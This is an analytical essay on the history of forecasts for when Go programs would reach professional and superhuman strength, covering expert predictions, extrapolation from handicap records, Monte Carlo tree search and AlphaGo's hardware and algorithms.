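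The moderator asked everyone in the room for a show of hands. About 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend the conference, but the vote does not show what any one of them thought, so it is wrong to say that each gave a forecast. Hands went up for dates several decades away and people laughed at the answer that turned out to be correct, which is some evidence of pessimism, but the vote gives no usable median date.

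### Ten years or five

Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the 2001 survey, changed his mind as the programs improved. In *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article he wrote with two colleagues, he said he found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. The article reported that programs improved rapidly after programmers first applied Monte Carlo methods to Go around 2005, but more slowly in the few years before 2014.

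Rémi Coulom, who had invented Monte Carlo tree search and written the program Crazy Stone, gave the best-known forecast that March. Crazy Stone had just beaten Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. When a journalist asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap, he replied, "I think maybe ten years," but added that he did not like to make predictions.

Coulom had reason to be cautious, because Zen had beaten a 9-dan professional with the same handicap two years earlier, and no program had yet beaten a professional with fewer stones in the matches listed on computer-go.info. The journalist thought that even ten years might prove too optimistic, and some Go players doubted that computers would ever succeed. Coulom was not especially pessimistic among those interviewed for that article, though people now quote him as an example of pessimism.

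Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, made a much closer forecast. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) recalled asking him at an AI conference in early 2015 how long a superhuman Go program would take to build, and Bowling said at most five years. Brundage published this in March 2016, after AlphaGo's first win had become public, and did not report Bowling's reasons.

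The forecasts' errors are measured against two dates. Google Research's *AlphaGo* gives October 2015 as the first time a program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, when AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. A program called Fuego had already beaten one of the world's top players on a 9-by-9 board in 2009. For forecasts about the world champion or superhuman play, the table uses AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

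| Forecaster | Made in | Wording | Threshold | Date implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | "even more difficult" than chess | A reasonable game | None | Not measurable |
| Levy | Before 1994, by his own account | No match win "by 1994" | Beat a professional | After 1994 | Correct |
| Hut | 1997 | "a hundred years", maybe longer | Beat humans, taken as the champion | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
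| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | About 60% | Become Go champion | Before 2020 | Brier score 0.16 |
| Levy | After 1994, by his own account | "2035 or thereabouts" | World champion level | 2035 | 19 years late |
| Hsu | 2007 | "within 10 years" | World champion level | By 2017 | Correct |
| Coulom | 2014 | "maybe ten years" | Beat a professional without a handicap | 2024 | 8 years late |
| Bowling | 2015, as Brundage recalled | "a maximum of five years" | Superhuman play | By 2020 | Correct |

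The two thresholds were only five months apart, so the errors are nearly the same whichever one a forecaster had in mind. Nobody could have counted on so short a gap, because Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, well below the best players in the world, and a program that improved more slowly could have taken years to get from one level to the other.

The forecasts labelled correct were also easier to get right than the others. Hsu and Bowling each named a latest date, so a program that won any time before then would have proved them right. Coulom named an approximate date, which could have been too early or too late. Bowling's single best guess would presumably have been earlier than 2020.

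### "Experts said ten years"

After DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, people at the company and elsewhere said that experts had not expected it for another decade. Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected, and that the claim arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He traced one version of the claim to Coulom's remark in *Wired*. He and others had said before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic.

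Cook's questions in 1997 came closest to a survey, but he asked them informally, among people interested in computer Go. He did so nearly two decades before AlphaGo, so the answers cannot show what experts thought in 2014 or 2015. Coulom's opinion carried weight because few people knew more about Go programs, but he was one person, and the summary leaves out his caveat.

The other famous quotations have a similar problem. After AlphaGo won, journalists and commentators had a reason to repeat Hut's forecast of a hundred years, because it was so badly wrong. They had much less reason to look for people who had said in 1997 that it would take twenty years. The table has the same bias, so the share of correct forecasts in it is not a reliable measure of how accurate experts were in general. Brundage's counterexamples are open to the same objection, because he was arguing against the claim that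 everyone was surprised, and he published Bowling's answer only once it looked good.

One of his examples does help explain why informed people could disagree so widely. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, described a gathering of specialists about a year before the announcement. They generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go, but this forecast was conditional and had no date. Someone who expected Go to remain the work of very small teams could reasonably have said ten years, while someone who expected a large company to take it up could reasonably have said five or fewer. It is unclear from Coulom's short answer which he was assuming.

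## Go forecasts by extrapolation, 2008 to 2015

Monte Carlo tree search gave Go forecasters a trend to extrapolate. Between 2008 and 2014, several forecasters estimated when a program would play level with the best professionals, mostly by assuming that programs' strength, measured in handicap stones, would rise at a steady rate. Their estimates ranged from 2015 to 2040.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

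Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a rule for scoring positions, which nobody could write for Go. In its simplest form, it uses only the rules that determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game. To judge a move, the program plays many random games from the resulting position and counts the wins. In IEEE Spectrum's example, the program wins 73% of the random games after move A and 54% of those after move B, so A looks better.

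Random games alone would be misleading, because a move can do well simply by setting a trap that only a random opponent would fall into. The program therefore also keeps a tree of positions that can arise from the current one, with a count of tries and wins for every move in it. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches the edge, choosing each one by the results so far.
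2. From there it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the counts of every move on its path through the tree, and discards the rest of the random game.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The choice in the first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. The best-known rule, UCT, comes from a paper that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in September 2006. The program picks the move with the highest value of

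w/n + c·√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins among those tries, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. Let c be 1, and suppose that A has won 73% of 900 tries and B 54% of 100. A then scores 0.82 and B 0.80, so the program tries A again. If B had won 11 of only 20 tries, it would score 1.13, and the program would try B.

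As the counts build up, the program spends most of its tries on each side's better replies, so a move that relies on a trap stops looking good. Programmers also added shortcuts. One, RAVE, gives a bonus to every point where the program placed a stone in a random game it won, which provides a rough first estimate for untried moves. Another makes the random games less random, for example by having the program defend stones about to be captured.

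### Why faster machines helped

A program can stop this cycle at any moment and play the best move it has found, so it can always use more speed. It normally plays the move with the most wins, because a win rate based on a few tries is unreliable. A move that wins 7 of 10 tries has a higher win rate than one that wins 65,000 of 100,000, but if the true rate is 65%, the typical error is 15 percentage points after 10 tries and 0.15 points after 100,000. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the error and extends the tree further along the promising lines. Because the random games are independent, programmers could split them among hundreds of processors.

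Nick Wedd, who runs computer-go.info, credited UCT in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* with making extra processing power useful to Go programs again. Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues, some of whom worked on the program MoGo, credited the new search method with a tremendous improvement over the three years to 2008. On a computer Go mailing list, a programmer who signed as GCP argued that Go had in effect adopted the brute-force methods of chess, and that faster hardware and further software changes would eventually make programs stronger than humans.

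Others expected the gains to run out. Ingo Althöfer recalled in the forum thread *Provocative Question* that several programmers had told him the method would soon hit some threshold. He had believed them, but by the time he wrote, he no longer knew what to expect. The programmers had in effect forecast an S-curve, as some chess programmers had in 1981, but did not say where it would level off.

### Hearn's 32 years

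On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, after receiving a nine-stone handicap. American Go E-Journal (2008) reported that MoGo ran on 800 processors of a borrowed European supercomputer and won the one-hour game by 1½ points. Kim also played three faster games against MoGo, winning when it had nine and eleven handicap stones and losing when it had twelve.

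Bob Hearn, an AI researcher at Dartmouth College and a ranked Go player (Torrice, 2009, *Robert Hearn, computer scientist*), was in the audience. In *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008), he wrote that most spectators had expected a slaughter, and that human superiority might be coming to an end if Moore's law held up. He then tried to work out when it might end.

After the match, one of MoGo's programmers mentioned that a version with twice the computation beat the baseline version 63% of the time, and that this seemed to continue as they added more. Hearn set out his reasoning on the computer Go mailing list that month. He took a 63% win rate as half a stone, so gaining a stone required two doublings, or four times the compute. He took Moore's law to mean a doubling every two years, which made four years per stone. Kim had said that even eight stones would be difficult for him,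 so Hearn put the remaining gap at eight:

years = stones to gain × doublings per stone × years per doubling = 8 × 2 × 2 = 32.

That puts a program level with Kim in 2040, on a machine about 65,000 times as fast as the one in Portland.

The formula multiplies its factors, so an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion. A 63% score corresponds to a lead of about 92 Elo points, so Hearn was treating a stone as worth about 185 points. The wait would be 16 years if each doubling gained a whole stone, and 48 years if it gained a third of a stone. The gap of eight stones was uncertain too. Kim also estimated MoGo's strength at two or three dan, and by Wedd's conversion an 8-dan professional equals an amateur of about 8⅔ dan. These estimates would leave about six stones to gain and cut the wait to between 23 and 27 years.

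David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, saw the same game as Hearn but made a much bolder extrapolation that day. He told the American Go E-Journal that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and that the next nine would "fall quickly now". At the same rate, programs would have been level with Kim by August 2009.

*Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* contains the data for a third answer. Hearn noted that in 1997 Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, had beaten HandTalk even though she gave it 25 stones. Going from 25 stones to nine in eleven years is a gain of nearly 1½ stones a year, and at that rate the handicap reaches zero in late 2014. But HandTalk also won two games out of three against trainee professionals in 1997 with eleven stones. By Wedd's conversion, that equals nearly 14 stones against Myungwan Kim. Starting from 14 moves the date to around 2029, about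 fifteen years later, though both starting points come from the same program in the same year.

### What the calculation held fixed

Hearn had little confidence in his own number. He thought it optimistic to assume that doublings would keep producing 63% win rates, especially since MoGo had scored them against a weaker version of itself. A faster copy can exploit the slower one's particular mistakes, which may help much less against other opponents. He also thought it pessimistic to assume that the algorithm would not improve, though he guessed that improvements would take only about a decade off the 32 years. A total of ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable" to him.

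Hearn also held the budget fixed, because he assumed a future supercomputer comparable, for its day, to MoGo's. One reply on the mailing list challenged this assumption. MoGo's team had almost obtained 3,000 processors for the match, and the largest machines of 2008 had 65,000 or even 128,000. Going from MoGo's 800 processors to 128,000 is a little over seven doublings, nearly half of the sixteen in Hearn's calculation, and a team with enough money could have had them at once. The same reply suggested that computer speed might double every 18 months, in which case the remaining nine or so doublings would take about 13 years. Allowing for better algorithms as well, the writer expected success in about ten years, or around 2018.

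Hearn posted his calculation again in February 2009, when he wanted figures for a talk at a scientific meeting in Chicago. One person who replied expected professional-level programs within twenty years, and agreed with David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, that serious improvements in algorithms were still to come.

Results from the following months supported the critics. According to computer-go.info's list of matches, the program Crazy Stone, running on eight processor cores, beat the 4-dan professional Kaori Aoba with an eight-stone handicap in September 2008. Allowing for Aoba's lower rank, that win was about as good as MoGo's. Hearn's rule implies that a program with a hundredth of the processors should be more than three stones weaker. In December Crazy Stone beat her again with seven stones, also on eight cores. These were single games, and the cores were not all equally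 fast, but either Crazy Stone had much better software than MoGo or most of MoGo's 800 processors were adding little against a human opponent.

The evidence became stronger in March 2012, when Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of only four stones. Zen ran on four personal computers with 22 cores between them. By Hearn's rule, this hardware should have made Zen 2.6 stones weaker than MoGo if their cores were equally fast, or 1.7 stones weaker if core speed had risen at the pace of Moore's law since 2008. Zen was five stones stronger. If the rule is roughly right about hardware, better software had added between 6.7 and 7.6 stones in under four years. Hearn had allowed for software gains equal to about a decade of hardware progress, or two and a half stones, over the whole forecast.

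### Forecasts from observed strength

A forecaster who plots playing strength against time doesn't have to account for algorithms and budgets separately, because the programs' results already reflect both. Hiroshi Yamashita did this in 2011. Chess Programming Wiki's *Hiroshi Yamashita* lists him as the author of the Go program Aya and the shogi (Japanese chess) program YSS. According to Brundage, he extended the trend and predicted that Go programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Brundage does not say which ratings Yamashita used, what curve he fitted or where he set the threshold.

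The match results available at the time lead to a similar date. In August 2011 Zen beat Kozo Hayashi, a 6-dan professional, with a five-stone handicap. The handicap had fallen from nine stones to five in three years, and at that rate it would reach zero in the spring of 2015. Hayashi ranked lower than Kim, though, and correcting for that by two-thirds of a stone moves the date to the autumn of 2016.

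Zen's grades on the KGS server give another series. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists it at 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, a gain of 1.3 grades a year. If a top professional is worth 9-dan on that scale, as Wedd assumes, Zen would reach that level around the end of 2014 at this rate. But Zen had already reached 3-dan in 2009. If the series starts from that level, the gain falls to 0.7 grades a year and the date moves to 2018.

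After AlphaGo's victory, one commentator reconstructed a forecast that somebody could have made in June 2012. Zen was 5-dan, the best players were less than five stones ahead, and Grace found that programs had gained about a stone a year for decades. At that rate, programs would catch up in about five years, in 2017, with an uncertainty of one or two stones, and therefore one or two years. AlphaGo took a little under four years. The reconstruction is simple enough to be believable, but its author already knew the outcome when choosing the inputs.

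The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the same rate and arrived at a much later date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". That implies a gap of about ten grades. But in March 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, so one stone a year would have closed the gap by about 2018. Bostrom may have reached ten grades by counting each of the nine professional dan as a full step above the amateur ones, although each is worth only about a third of a stone. His sentence doesn't show whether he did this.

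"Ten years" was a popular answer whatever the programs' strength. In 2008, when programs needed a nine-stone handicap, it was Hearn's intuition. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player noted that Zen had been 1-dan only about two years earlier, then guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. At two grades a year, the remaining four would have taken two years. Coulom said ten years in 2014. *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), a Japanese article on computer Go and deep learning, reports that after the exhibition games of March 2015 people still expected an even win over a professional to take about ten years. The gap had shrunk by about five stones since 2008, but the expected wait had not changed. These were different people, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but most of them evidently did not divide the remaining gap by the rate of progress.

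| Forecast | Made in | What it extended | Stones a year | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshay | 2008 | One year's gain in strength | 9 | 2009, if the rate held |
| Hearn | 2008 | Compute, with fixed algorithms | 0.25 | 2040 |
| Reply to Hearn | 2008 | Compute, with bigger machines and better algorithms | Not stated | About 2018 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Observed strength | Not reported | 2015 |
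| Reconstruction from Zen | After AlphaGo, as of 2012 | Observed strength | 1 | 2017 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Observed strength | 1 | About 2024 |

### The handicap record in autumn 2015

Anyone could have repeated the extrapolation in the autumn of 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Three results in computer-go.info's list show the lowest handicaps at which programs had beaten leading professionals. MoGo beat Kim with nine stones in August 2008, and Zen beat Takemiya with four in March 2012. In March 2015 DolBaram beat Chikun Cho, another 9-dan, again with four. Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three stones at the same event.

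If the handicap was h₁ at time t₁ and h₂ at a later time t₂, a straight line through the two results reaches an even game at

t₂ + h₂ × (t₂ − t₁)/(h₁ − h₂).

| Results used | Stones gained per year | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 and March 2012 | 1.4 | February 2015 |
| August 2008 and March 2015 | 0.76 | Mid-2020 |
| All three, by least squares | 0.78 | Spring 2019 |
| March 2012 and March 2015 | 0 | Never |

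AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the first line's prediction was 13 months too early and the second line's was more than four years too late. The most accurate forecast used the oldest data, and adding three more years of results made it less accurate.

Many people noticed the flat stretch after 2012. Araki (2017), in *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, a doctoral thesis on computer Go, says that programs improved rapidly from about 2006 but hardly at all between about 2012 and 2015. Brundage saw a slowdown in the highest ranks on KGS and thought it would probably have led Yamashita to revise his forecast. Ratings on CGOS, a server where programs play each other, cannot confirm the slowdown because the server was out of action from 2012 to 2015. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, shows slow progress there from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016.

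The handicap results are too coarse to establish that progress had stopped completely. Zen beat Takemiya in only one game at four stones, although it had also beaten him with five. In June 2012, Zen beat one professional and lost to another with four stones. If the win over Takemiya was lucky and the true gap was then five stones, the line from 2008 to 2012 would reach an even game in the autumn of 2016 instead of February 2015, and the line from 2012 to 2015 would reach one in 2027 instead of never.

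### How comparable the results are

Wedd listed several weaknesses in these data, starting with hardware. An event in November 2014 used laptops with two cores, while AlphaGo used more than a thousand processors against Fan Hui. A program might win with fewer stones simply because it ran on a bigger machine, and a single line through the results does not account for this. The hardware figures can also be uncertain. The site's entry for MoGo's win lists 800 nodes with four cores each, while the reports from the congress give 800 processors or cores in total. By Hearn's rule, that fourfold difference is worth one stone.

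The ratings are another problem, because players' grades come from national associations and internet servers whose scales differ considerably, and Wedd treated nearly all of them alike. He also warned that a "leading program" in the list may be a grade or so weaker than the strongest of its time. Humans can also learn a program's weaknesses, though he thought this had become harder once programs used random games to choose their moves.

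To put all the games on one scale, Wedd assumed that an amateur grade is always worth one stone and a professional grade a third of a stone. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½, because the stronger player moves first after the handicap stones are placed. The corrected line through the first two results reaches the level of a 9-dan professional in the summer of 2014, and the one through the first and last results in the summer of 2019. The corrections make these dates six months to a year earlier, a small change compared with the five-year difference between the two lines.

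His assumption that a stone means the same at every level is harder to correct for. Nobody could check it at the top of the scale until programs reached that level. If each further stone took more work than the last, a line fitted while programs were weak would predict professional-level play too early. Grace found some evidence for this in hardware, where each doubling of speed added fewer Elo points as Go programs got stronger. She still estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress, or half a stone a year, which is twice the rate in Hearn's calculation.

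### The input, the window and the curve

Hearn's forecast and the line through the handicaps of 2008 and 2011 both start from MoGo's game in Portland and assume a constant gain in stones per year. Hearn's forecast gives 2040 and the handicap line gives 2015 only because they use different rates. Hearn's rate is the strength a fixed algorithm would gain from faster hardware, while the handicap line includes the effect of every source of improvement, including new algorithms and larger machines.

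Forecasts extrapolated from compute can be too early or too late. The Deep Thought team's chess forecast was too early because the team overestimated how much extra speed would improve play. Hearn's Go forecast was too late because software improved faster than Hearn expected. A forecaster who uses compute has to estimate both how much better hardware will help and how quickly software will improve.

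The choice of curve also matters. An exponential curve assumes that programs close the same fraction of the remaining gap every year, rather than the same number of stones. Fitted to the results of 2008 and 2012, it halves the handicap about every three years, reaching one stone in the spring of 2018 but never zero. Fitted to 2008 and 2015, it reaches one stone only in 2026. A straight line gives 2015 as the date for an even game when fitted to the first pair of results, 2020 when fitted to the second, and no date when fitted to only the last two results. The forecast therefore depended at least as much on which results were used as on the choice of curve.

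Forecasters had no reliable way to choose in advance which years to extrapolate from. A longer period normally averages out luck in individual games, but here it combined years of rapid gains with years of almost none. The line from 2008 to 2012 was only about a year off in the end, but it implied that programs would be playing professionals on even terms by March 2015, when they still needed four handicap stones against Cho. A forecaster who checked the line against that result would have had good reason to abandon it, seven months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

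## AlphaGo and the trend, 2015 to 2017

In March 2015 the best Go programs still needed four handicap stones to beat a leading professional. A year later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap. This was hard to predict from the earlier match records, which came mostly from programs that very small teams had written and run on modest machines. AlphaGo may have broken the trend in those records, or the trend may only have reflected what was possible on a small budget.

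### The matches

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and won 3–0, according to a University of Alberta timeline.

AlphaGo's first match, against Fan Hui, was closer than the formal score suggests. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, reports that the two also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and that Fan won two of them. The players had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

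Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the year in which a program became better than every human. Three wins against Ke Jie that May don't quite prove it, but in October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 games out of 100 against the one he had faced, a lead of about 360 Elo points. If Elo differences add up as they should, the new version was stronger than Ke Jie as long as the May version could beat him more than 11% of the time. Requiring a program to be better than every human puts the crossing date 14 months after the Lee Sedol match.

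### How the networks changed the search

Older Monte Carlo programs spent many of their tries on poor moves and judged positions by playing them out with partly random moves. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers to fit examples.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. The network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind then trained a copy further by playing it against earlier versions of itself.

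The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. DeepMind had first trained it on every position from complete human games, but neighbouring positions are so alike that the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

In the search, the policy network mainly affects which move the program tries next. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

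average result so far + c·P·√N/(1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, and n, N and c are the move's tries, all tries in the position and a constant, as in the older UCT rule. Under UCT, a program has to try every move at least once before it can compare them. Under AlphaGo's rule, an untried move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus forty times as large as one with a probability of 1%, so the program may never look at the second move at all.

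When the search reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a single fast game played out from there to the end. A single value-network estimate was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

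DeepMind measured what each network contributed by switching off parts of AlphaGo on a single machine. Without either network, AlphaGo's Elo rating was 1457, below the 1929 of the Go program Crazy Stone, which used more hand-written Go knowledge in its random games. Adding the policy network raised AlphaGo's rating to 2416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2890, close to Fan Hui's 2908.

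### Brundage's case for hardware

Brundage published his analysis the day before the match against Lee began. He thought AlphaGo was impressive, but argued that people should be somewhat less surprised by it once they considered its computers, its training data and the size of its team.

His main evidence was DeepMind's own hardware test. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on different numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster. The table shows versions from that test next to Crazy Stone. The last column converts the lead into amateur dan grades on KGS, each worth roughly 230 Elo points according to the paper.

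| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 5.4 |

Brundage's figures match the paper. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about a grade better than Crazy Stone. The same algorithm gained nearly 1,000 points with the most hardware, enough to go from amateur to professional strength. He concluded that human skill may cover a fairly small part of the possible range. He suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, hardware might have taken the same program from amateur to superhuman strength in one step.

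Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, and the paper has 20 authors. Facebook's rival project had one or two. He also pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games and that several of its designers knew Go well. A large, expert and well-equipped team ought to progress faster than a hobbyist, so he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had achieved the same result just by applying its existing Atari program to Go.

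Published counts of AlphaGo's processors differ, partly because writers have confused the versions. Silver and colleagues say the version that played Fan Hui had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The version with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs appears only in their hardware test, though Brundage's wording suggests that DeepMind used it against Fan. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives the smaller figures for the Lee match, but takes them from Silver and colleagues' paper, which came out before that match. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the larger figures for the Lee match and add 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, but they say the exact number is unknown. The confusion over which version played Fan makes little difference to Brundage's argument, because the two versions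 are only 28 Elo points apart.

The one-GPU version is a bigger problem for him. More than half of the gain from hardware, 557 points out of 987, came from adding a second GPU. Silver and colleagues do not explain this, but all these single-machine versions ran 40 searches in parallel, and one GPU was probably too slow to evaluate positions for all of them. If so, the one-GPU version was poorly balanced and does not fairly represent AlphaGo on a small budget. With two GPUs, which an enthusiast could have bought, AlphaGo was already three and a half grades ahead of Crazy Stone.

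The comparison is still approximate. Crazy Stone had five seconds per move in the main tournament, while the AlphaGo versions had two in the hardware test. The ratings in that test also came from games between AlphaGo versions. A faster copy may beat a slower one more easily than it would beat a different opponent, as Hearn had suspected of MoGo.

### Several states of the art

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) had already proposed making such comparisons fairer by tracking several "states of the art" rather than one, such as the best result on an ordinary consumer computer and the best on the world's largest cluster. Forecasters would state, and where possible measure, the computing power, data and human effort behind each result.

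Forecasters need to separate hardware from software because each affects the other. Faster hardware lets a fixed algorithm produce better results, or the same results sooner. It also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. New software can also make more hardware useful. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on 50 GPUs with DistBelief, a Google system for spreading the training of one network over many machines.

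A program's score on a task is weaker evidence of progress in AI if experts had to tune the program by hand for that task. A forecast should also include how many researchers are working on the problem and how good they are, because they produce the new algorithms. Brundage suggested counting research years, adjusted for quality, or using funding as a substitute.

Applied to Go, the method produces at least two series. One covers programs written by one or two people and run on a few dozen processors, such as Crazy Stone and Zen. The other covers programs by large teams with clusters, and it had almost no members before AlphaGo. The closest was MoGo, which ran on a supercomputer in 2008. A forecaster using the method could have seen that the handicap trend did not apply to DeepMind, but would have had too few points to draw a new trend and predict when DeepMind would succeed.

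### From GPUs to Lee Sedol

In his March analysis, Brundage also made his own forecast. He plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of GPUs and extended the trend from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes, closer to what AlphaGo would have against Lee. This gave a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level.

The paper's numbers give a similar answer. Between 8 and 280 GPUs, AlphaGo gained about 54 points per doubling. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings, which would add about 390 points:

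3168 + 7.2 × 54 ≈ 3560.

The answer depends on which versions the forecaster uses. Extrapolating from the gain between the two largest versions gives about 3470. Fitting a line through all eight GPU counts in the test gives about 3830, which is higher because the line includes the large gain from adding a second GPU.

Brundage assumed that returns to hardware would stay about the same at higher levels of skill, and acknowledged that they might not. He also had to assume that more thinking time is as useful as more chips. The Deep Thought team had made the first assumption about chess, and its forecast was about 300 points too high.

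AlphaGo's 4–1 win is consistent with his estimate but a weak test of it, because a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five nearly 20% of the time. DeepMind had also kept improving the program. Demis Hassabis had said the team was working on every part of it, and Brundage expected significant gains from better algorithms as well as from thinking time. The result does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

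Just before the first game, public forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and 64% chance, respectively, of winning the match. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.13, about half the score of a 50% forecast.

### AlphaGo as a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, takes AlphaGo as evidence that AI ability can rise suddenly. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little new AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Each of its ingredients had precursors, he says, but a graph of their playing strength would not rise smoothly to AlphaGo's. If he is right, forecasters cannot assume that steady technical progress will bring a steady rise in ability.

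Yudkowsky debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual progress. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had not disagreed. Readers pointed out that the two forecasting sites had given it about 65%. He replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone who used those sites. The win over Fan Hui had already been public for weeks when these forecasts were made, so they are poor evidence of how surprising AlphaGo was when it first appeared.

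A stronger answer from people who expect gradual progress is that DeepMind spent far more on Go than anyone before it. Go programs earn little money, so nobody else had much reason to spend heavily on them. When a technology is valuable, competitors are already spending on it, so a newcomer is less likely to leap ahead. But this answer depends on investors recognising the value in advance. If few groups are seriously trying to build general AI, one of them could gain a similar lead.

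Neither side's argument includes the size of the jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, has a method for measuring one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses a jump as the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once:

jump in years = (new level − level expected from the trend) / past gain per year.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of past progress, and large if it equals more. Its 21 case studies include chess but not Go. In the chess ratings it used, which run from 1984 to 2018, it found no jump of more than ten years. The most notable was a four-year jump in 2008.

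Applying the formula to AlphaGo requires a rate of past progress. The table uses three of the rates from the handicap record: 1.4 stones a year from 2008 to 2012, one stone a year over the previous three decades, and 0.78 stones a year from 2008 to 2015. It counts one KGS grade as one stone and uses Crazy Stone's level as the level expected in autumn 2015.

| AlphaGo version | Jump at 1.4 stones a year | At 1 stone a year | At 0.78 stones a year |
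|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 GPUs | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 8 GPUs | 3.0 years | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 280 GPUs | 3.8 years | 5.4 years | 6.9 years |

None of these figures reaches ten years, so AlphaGo would not count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. At the two slower rates, the versions with eight or more GPUs still exceed the four-year chess jump of 2008, but at 1.4 stones a year even the largest version falls slightly short of it. The method divides by the yearly rate of progress, so it gives no answer if progress had stopped by 2012. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, which fits the table.

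Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s on, but this rate is a poor measure of AlphaGo's jump. They converted grades into Elo with a European formula, while DeepMind's figures put a grade at about 230 points. Dividing the largest version's lead of 1,239 points by 84 makes the jump seem much bigger, at nearly 15 years of progress, but it mixes these two scales. The average also includes AlphaGo and its successors, which are part of the jump being measured.

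### Testing the two readings

Small machines were probably not the main reason the older programs were so much weaker than AlphaGo. MoGo still needed nine handicap stones on its supercomputer, and Zen did better four years later on four personal computers. Brundage proposed running Crazy Stone or the latest Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, which would have tested this more directly.

Like AlphaGo, Facebook's program darkfmcts3 combined a neural network with tree search. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, though only 8 CPUs, and reached 5-dan on KGS, a grade below Crazy Stone. AlphaGo running on two GPUs was several grades stronger than darkfmcts3. The hardware used during play therefore explains much less of AlphaGo's lead than Brundage's comparison with the one-GPU version suggests.

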